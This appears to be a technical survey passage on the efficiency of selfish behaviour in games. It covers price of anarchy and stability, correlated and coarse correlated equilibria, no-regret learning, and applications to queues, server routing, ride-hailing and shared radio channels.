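The ratio grows without limit as the number of machines increases. If m agents with unit jobs choose uniformly among m machines, the expected load of the fullest machine is of order log m / log log m, and for ten machines it is about 2.75. Patient queues also reach their price of anarchy, 1.58, under uniform mixing, but their loss depends only on how many servers stay empty. Here the fullest machine determines the cost, and the chance that some machine is heavily overloaded rises with the number of machines.

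Individual agents do better than this measure suggests. An agent could always pick a machine at random and share it, on average, with 1/m of everyone else's work, so its expected cost in equilibrium is at most 2 − 1/m times the optimum.

### Congestion games in which no signal restores the optimum

With unit jobs, a mediator can remove the whole loss by sending each agent to a different machine. In linear congestion games, players choose sets of facilities, such as roads, and each facility's cost rises linearly with its number of users. Part of the loss can remain in these games, where Christodoulou and Koutsoupias showed that the correlated price of stability is between 1.577 and 1.6.

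A two-player version of their construction shows why a signal can have no effect. Each player can choose a route over a shared road, which costs 1 per user, or a route over a private road, which costs 1.6. Every route also includes a small road that costs 0.5 per user. The small road on one player's shared route is also on the other player's private route. Each entry gives the first player's total cost, then the second's.

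| | Second player: shared | Second player: private |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: shared** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.0, 2.6 |
| **First player: private** | 2.6, 2.0 | 2.1, 2.1 |

The shared route costs each player 0.1 less than the private one, whatever the other player does. A player told to take the private route will therefore take the shared one instead, so the only correlated equilibrium sends both players over the shared road. Their total cost is 5.0, compared with 4.2 if both avoid it. As the cost of the private roads falls towards 1.5, the ratio of these totals rises towards 1.25. The same construction gives a ratio of 1.54 with ten players, and the ratio approaches 1.577 as the number of players grows.

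The upper bound uses a potential, defined for each road as the cost the first user would have alone, plus the cost the second would have on joining, and so on, summed over all roads. When a player switches to a lower-cost route, the potential falls by exactly as much as her cost does. If players start at the optimum and make such switches one at a time until no one can improve, they reach a Nash equilibrium whose potential is no higher than the optimum's. With linear costs, the potential is between half the total cost and the total cost, so this equilibrium has at most twice the optimum's total cost. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias lower the factor to 1.6 by also using the fact that, at equilibrium, no player gains by switching to her route in the optimum.

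The optimum in the example requires each player to accept a cost 0.1 higher so that the other's cost falls by 0.5. In the patient game, a central schedule for queues requires no such sacrifice, so their correlated price of stability is 1. Queues that cared about delay would be more like the players in the road example.

### From equilibrium bounds to learners

When players repeat the same game, a bound on equilibria can also apply to the results of learning. Suppose every player's regret is at most ε per round. If the players repeat what they did in a past round picked at random, none can gain more than ε on average by committing to one fixed action instead, so the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of ε. Swap regret, a stricter measure, is what a player would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. If every player's swap regret per round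 goes to zero, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

A price-of-anarchy bound also applies to learners if its proof only compares each player's cost with what a fixed action would have cost. The proof of the 2.5 bound for linear congestion games does this. For simplicity, suppose a road's cost to each user equals the number of users on it, and let C be the total cost per round, averaged over many rounds.

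1. A player without regret pays no more on average than if she had always used her route in the optimum.
2. On a road with n users in some round and n* in the optimum, each of those n* players would pay at most n + 1. So C is at most the average of n*(n + 1), summed over the roads.
3. For whole numbers, n*(n + 1) is at most (5/3)n*² + (1/3)n². Summed over the roads, the first term is 5/3 of the optimal cost and the second averages C/3.
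4. So C ≤ (5/3) × optimum + C/3, which gives C ≤ 2.5 × optimum.

This argument does not require the players to randomize independently. Roughgarden's smoothness method generalizes the third step. If the players' costs after such individual switches always add up to at most λ times the optimum plus μ times the current cost, with μ below 1, then every coarse correlated equilibrium costs at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. For queues, the argument fails at the first step, because a learning queue compares payoffs within a single time step, while its backlog also depends on later time steps.

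Smoothness bounds can also be too pessimistic about learners. Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, show that the best such bound always covers a larger set of outcomes, in which only the players' combined regret, measured against their parts in the optimum, has to be zero or less. An example adapted from theirs has a large job, a small job and two machines. In the optimum, the large job uses the first machine at a cost of 2 and the small one uses the second at a cost of about 1. If both use the second machine, each has a cost of 100.

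Suppose both jobs use the second machine in every other round, and in the other rounds the small job moves to the first machine, where its cost is 1 and the large job's is 2. The average total cost is 101.5, about 34 times the optimum. The large job's regret is 48.5 per round, because its average cost would be only 2.5 if it always used the first machine. The small job's average cost is 50.5, compared with 100 if it always used the second machine, so its regret is −49.5. The two regrets sum to less than zero, so any smoothness bound must allow for this outcome, even though a no-regret learner with the large job would soon leave the second machine. Nadav and Roughgarden instead weight each player's regret separately, which can give tighter bounds for learners.

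### Which equilibrium the learners reach

Low regret does not determine where the learners end up. In *Learning and Games, day 4*, Tardos shows how no-regret play can lead to any coarse correlated equilibrium. The construction represents the equilibrium as a repeating list of joint moves, in which each combination appears in proportion to its probability in the equilibrium. Each player follows the list as long as all the others do, and switches to a standard no-regret algorithm as soon as someone departs from it.

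For example, suppose that the two queues from the one-step game, with servers of rates 0.75 and 0.6, receive fresh packets in every round. They can take turns at the fast server, which gives each the same average payoff as the mediator's coin flip. Neither has regret, and they reach the optimum. The best coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore a possible result of no-regret learning, and by the same construction, so is the worst.

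Tardos reports a theorem, proved with Kleinberg and Piliouras, about algorithms of the multiplicative-weights type, which include EXP3. If their steps are small enough, these algorithms converge in almost all congestion games to a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomizes. With two unit jobs and two machines, the equilibrium in which both agents flip coins is unstable. If one agent happens to use the first machine slightly more often, the second machine becomes slightly better for the other agent. That agent then uses the second machine more, which makes the first machine even better for the first agent. The agents soon settle on different machines, and the loss of 3/2 disappears.

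A pure equilibrium can still be bad. The ten queues that crowd the fast server are in such an equilibrium of the one-step game. Each queue strictly prefers to stay, so there is no symmetry to break.

The starting point can also matter. When k players split the cost of network links, the price of anarchy is k. Tardos cites a better guarantee, of order log³ k, if the players connect to a single source, join one at a time and adjust their routes only after all have joined. She lists as an open problem whether some simple dynamic leads to good outcomes more generally.

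### The cost of computing a good equilibrium

A mediator could avoid this uncertainty by calculating the best correlated equilibrium and recommending it. The textbook method is to solve a linear program with one variable for every combination of actions, which means ten billion variables for ten queues choosing among ten servers.

Many games have much shorter descriptions. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed in 2008 that an algorithm can find some correlated equilibrium in polynomial time in many such games, including congestion games, but that finding the best one is often NP-hard. Barman and Ligett later proved that in general it is NP-hard even to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one. So unless P = NP, no efficient learning algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the worst coarse correlated equilibrium in every game with a short description.

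The central schedule for queues avoids this difficulty because any schedule that keeps all queues stable is an equilibrium of the patient game. The scheduler therefore never has to search among equilibria for a good one.

### Coordinators that issue recommendations

How much a mediator can add depends on the game. *On the Value of Correlation* starts from an example by Aumann in which two players each choose between two actions, with possible payoffs of (5, 1), (4, 4), (1, 5) and (0, 0). The best Nash equilibria are (5, 1) and (1, 5), with a total of 6. A mediator can't always recommend (4, 4), because either player could then switch and get 5. But it can pick one of the three nonzero outcomes with equal probability and tell each player only their own action. A player told to play their part of (4, 4) doesn't know whether switching would bring 5 or 0, and on average it brings no gain. The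 expected total rises to 20/3 ≈ 6.67, still below the 8 that a central authority could enforce.

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that in games with two players and two actions each, a mediator can raise the total payoff of the best Nash equilibrium by a factor of at most 4/3. With a third player or a third action, there is no upper limit. They also study games in which every player picks one facility and the payoff falls as more players join, which is close to a single step of server choice. In these games, a mediator adds nothing when there are two players, but the gain can be arbitrarily large with three players and two facilities. If payoffs fall linearly, the gain is at most a factor of 1.618 for any number of players, and the worst example they found has a factor of 9/8.

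A mediator therefore can't raise the total for two queues in a single step, but it helps them by letting them take turns.

The computational problem arises in Im and colleagues' work on airports, where a coordinator recommends which aircraft should leave their gates. Each decision must be made within four minutes. The number of combinations doubles with every additional aircraft, and the full calculation exceeded the limit with nine or more. Their shortcut considers only Nash equilibria without randomization and picks among them. It stayed well within the limit even with 14 aircraft per decision, or 210 per hour, about twice the departure rate at Atlanta, one of the world's busiest airports.

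Choosing randomly among Nash equilibria gives up part of the benefit of correlation, because on average it can do no better than the best of those equilibria. In Aumann's example, it would reach at most 6. In the simulations the loss was modest, and airlines almost never deviated from the recommendations.

A coordinator may also have to learn the players' costs. Fang, Deshwal and Yu (2025) study this case in *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium*. Their coordinator selects a small set of joint actions, proposes a probability for each, and asks how much every player could save by ignoring the recommendations, which is that player's regret. It then adjusts the probabilities to reduce the average regret. In tests on a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, with 24 nodes and 76 links, regrets fell within relatively few rounds of questions.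 With four players, a deliberately diverse set of 15 joint actions left regrets about ten times smaller than a random set did.

This coordinator minimizes regret rather than total cost, so the equilibrium it looks for need not be a good one. It also asks each player only about switching to a single fixed action, which tests the coarse condition. Fang and colleagues argue that the coarse and full conditions are equivalent in convex games. But their proof replaces a player's reactions to instructions with an action that varies with what the others do, and a comparison with one fixed action does not cover that. The method also relies on honest answers, although a selfish player might exaggerate its regret to get better recommendations.

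### Waiting time as a price

In some models, selfish agents reach the optimum without a mediator. *Selfish Behavior and Resource Competition in Multi-Agent Systems* (Courcoubetis and Dimakis, 2025) studies a very large population of agents, such as drivers on a ride-hailing platform, who repeatedly queue for resources. Each agent maximizes its average reward per unit of time, and the queue at a popular resource grows until that resource is no better than the alternatives.

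Suppose there are 1,000 drivers. Each hour, 200 passengers at the airport want trips that pay $40, while city trips that pay $20 are always available. Every trip takes one hour. Drivers gather at the airport until the wait reaches one hour, because an airport trip then pays $40 for two hours of a driver's time, the same hourly rate as a city trip. At that point 200 drivers are on airport trips, 200 are waiting, and 600 work in the city, and together they earn $20,000 per hour. A dispatcher who sent only 200 drivers to the airport would eliminate the wait and raise the total to $24,000.

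The loss arises because a waiting driver could have been working. Now suppose trips take no time, so drivers spend all their time waiting, and the city has only 500 passengers per hour. The drivers spread out until an hour of waiting earns the same everywhere, with about 444 at the airport and 556 in the city. Every passenger gets a ride, and the drivers earn $18,000 per hour, the most possible.

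In general, Courcoubetis and Dimakis show that the equilibria are the solutions of one optimization problem, which maximizes

log(total reward per unit of time) − (time spent carrying out tasks).

All equilibria therefore give the same average reward. If tasks take no time, the second term vanishes and the equilibrium maximizes total reward. The rewards are then *proportionally fair*, meaning that if the agents switched to any other feasible division of the resources, their percentage gains and losses would add up to zero or less.

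Learners reach this outcome under replicator dynamics, in which a strategy gains followers when the logarithm of its reward is above the population's average. This is guaranteed if no single agent is large enough to affect the waiting times, tasks take no time, and the initial population uses all the strategies of at least one equilibrium. The last condition is needed because a strategy without followers never gains any. If tasks take time, learners still converge to an equilibrium, but it may not be optimal.

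This result assumes that waiting times adjust instantly. When queues and strategies change at similar speeds, Courcoubetis and Dimakis prove only that a system that starts near the set of equilibria stays near it. In a simulation based on New York taxi data for 64 regions, the most profitable strategies took over the population, but waiting times kept oscillating.

### Many small users and many slow servers

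A model with queues at the servers gives a less favorable result. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) models users who each split a stream of jobs among servers of different speeds, knowing how fast the servers are. Each user minimizes its own average response time across its jobs. The average response time at a server with service rate μ and load λ is 1/(μ − λ).

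In the two examples, the total cost is less than 0.4 percent above the minimum. In the first, two users each send 4 jobs per unit of time to servers with rates 8.5 and 0.6. They put a load of 7.656 on the fast server, slightly more than the optimal 7.631, and the total cost is 0.335 percent above the minimum. In the second, each user sends 3.25 jobs per unit of time, both use only the fast server, and the total cost is 0.396 percent above the minimum.

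But Kishor and Niyogi also prove that the loss has no upper limit. Their example has one server of rate 1, m − 1 servers of rate 1/m², a load close to the total capacity, and many small users. For ten servers, the total capacity is 1.09 and the load is 1.04. Small users equalize response times, so every server has the same spare capacity, 0.005. A central dispatcher would instead give each server spare capacity in proportion to the square root of its speed.

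| | Spare capacity, fast server | Jobs at fast server | Jobs at the nine slow servers together | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish users | 0.005 | 199 | 9 | 208 |
| Central dispatcher | 0.026 | 37 | 25 | 62 |

The selfish users have 3.3 times as many jobs in the system on average. With a hundred servers the ratio is 29.

The same loss is small when measured in capacity. If all ten servers were about 6 percent faster, the selfish users would have no more jobs in the system than the dispatcher has on the original servers. The system is also stable at any load below total capacity, since a user never sends jobs to a server that cannot keep up. This is much better than the factors of 1.58 and 2 for queues, but these users know the service rates and can split their traffic freely, and the servers store the jobs they have not yet processed.

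Selfish routing comes close to the optimum in this model when there are few users, because each bears much of the congestion it causes, and a single user would reach the optimum exactly. Kishor and Niyogi also propose a penalty that makes users count delays at fast servers more heavily. When users are equally large, the penalty moves load towards the slow servers, but it lowers the total cost only under further conditions, since too large a penalty moves too much load.

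### Channels on which collisions destroy everything

The third recent model is closest to the queues. *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet, 2026) studies devices that share radio channels. In each step, device i is active with probability pᵢ and sends on its chosen channel, much as a queue sends when it has a packet. If two active devices choose the same channel, both packets are lost instead of returning, so no backlog carries over to the next step.

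Here selfish behavior can push the total success rate far below the optimum. Suppose ten devices are each active half the time, one channel always works, and a second one works with probability 4⁻¹⁰, about one in a million. Even with all the others on the good channel, a device there succeeds in about one step in a thousand, far more often than it would on the bad channel. All ten therefore use the good channel and together succeed in about 1 percent of steps. A single device alone on that channel would succeed in 50 percent. With N devices, the optimum is at least 2ᴺ⁻¹/N times the selfish outcome, which is about 51 for N = 10.

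The good channel is better for every device whatever the others do, so crowding it is the only correlated equilibrium. A signal therefore can't help, and the correlated price of stability is also unbounded. In the queueing model, by contrast, a crowded server still works at full speed, so the only loss is the work the idle servers could have done.

Arroues-Paykin and colleagues prove that in this model, finding the best assignment of devices to channels is NP-hard even for a central controller when some devices are more active than others. A simple method assigns devices from most to least active, putting each where it adds the most, and achieves at least 1/√e, or about 61 percent, of the optimum.

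Selfish devices do well when the channels are of similar quality, each device is rarely active, and there are enough channels for the traffic. Let q be the highest activation probability and x the average load per channel, where a device with activation probability p contributes p/(1 − p). If all channels are equally good and x is at most 1/(1 − q), the price of anarchy is at most e^(qx)/(1 − q). For larger x, a second formula applies and grows almost exponentially.

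| Highest activation probability | Average load per channel | Upper bound on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 12.1 |

If the channels' success rates vary by 10 percent above or below a middle value, the bound rises by a factor of 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22. The theorem covers Nash equilibria in which devices know all the probabilities and do not randomize. How devices with different activity levels could learn to share the channels without a controller remains an open problem, because rarely active devices can seldom coordinate through their collisions.
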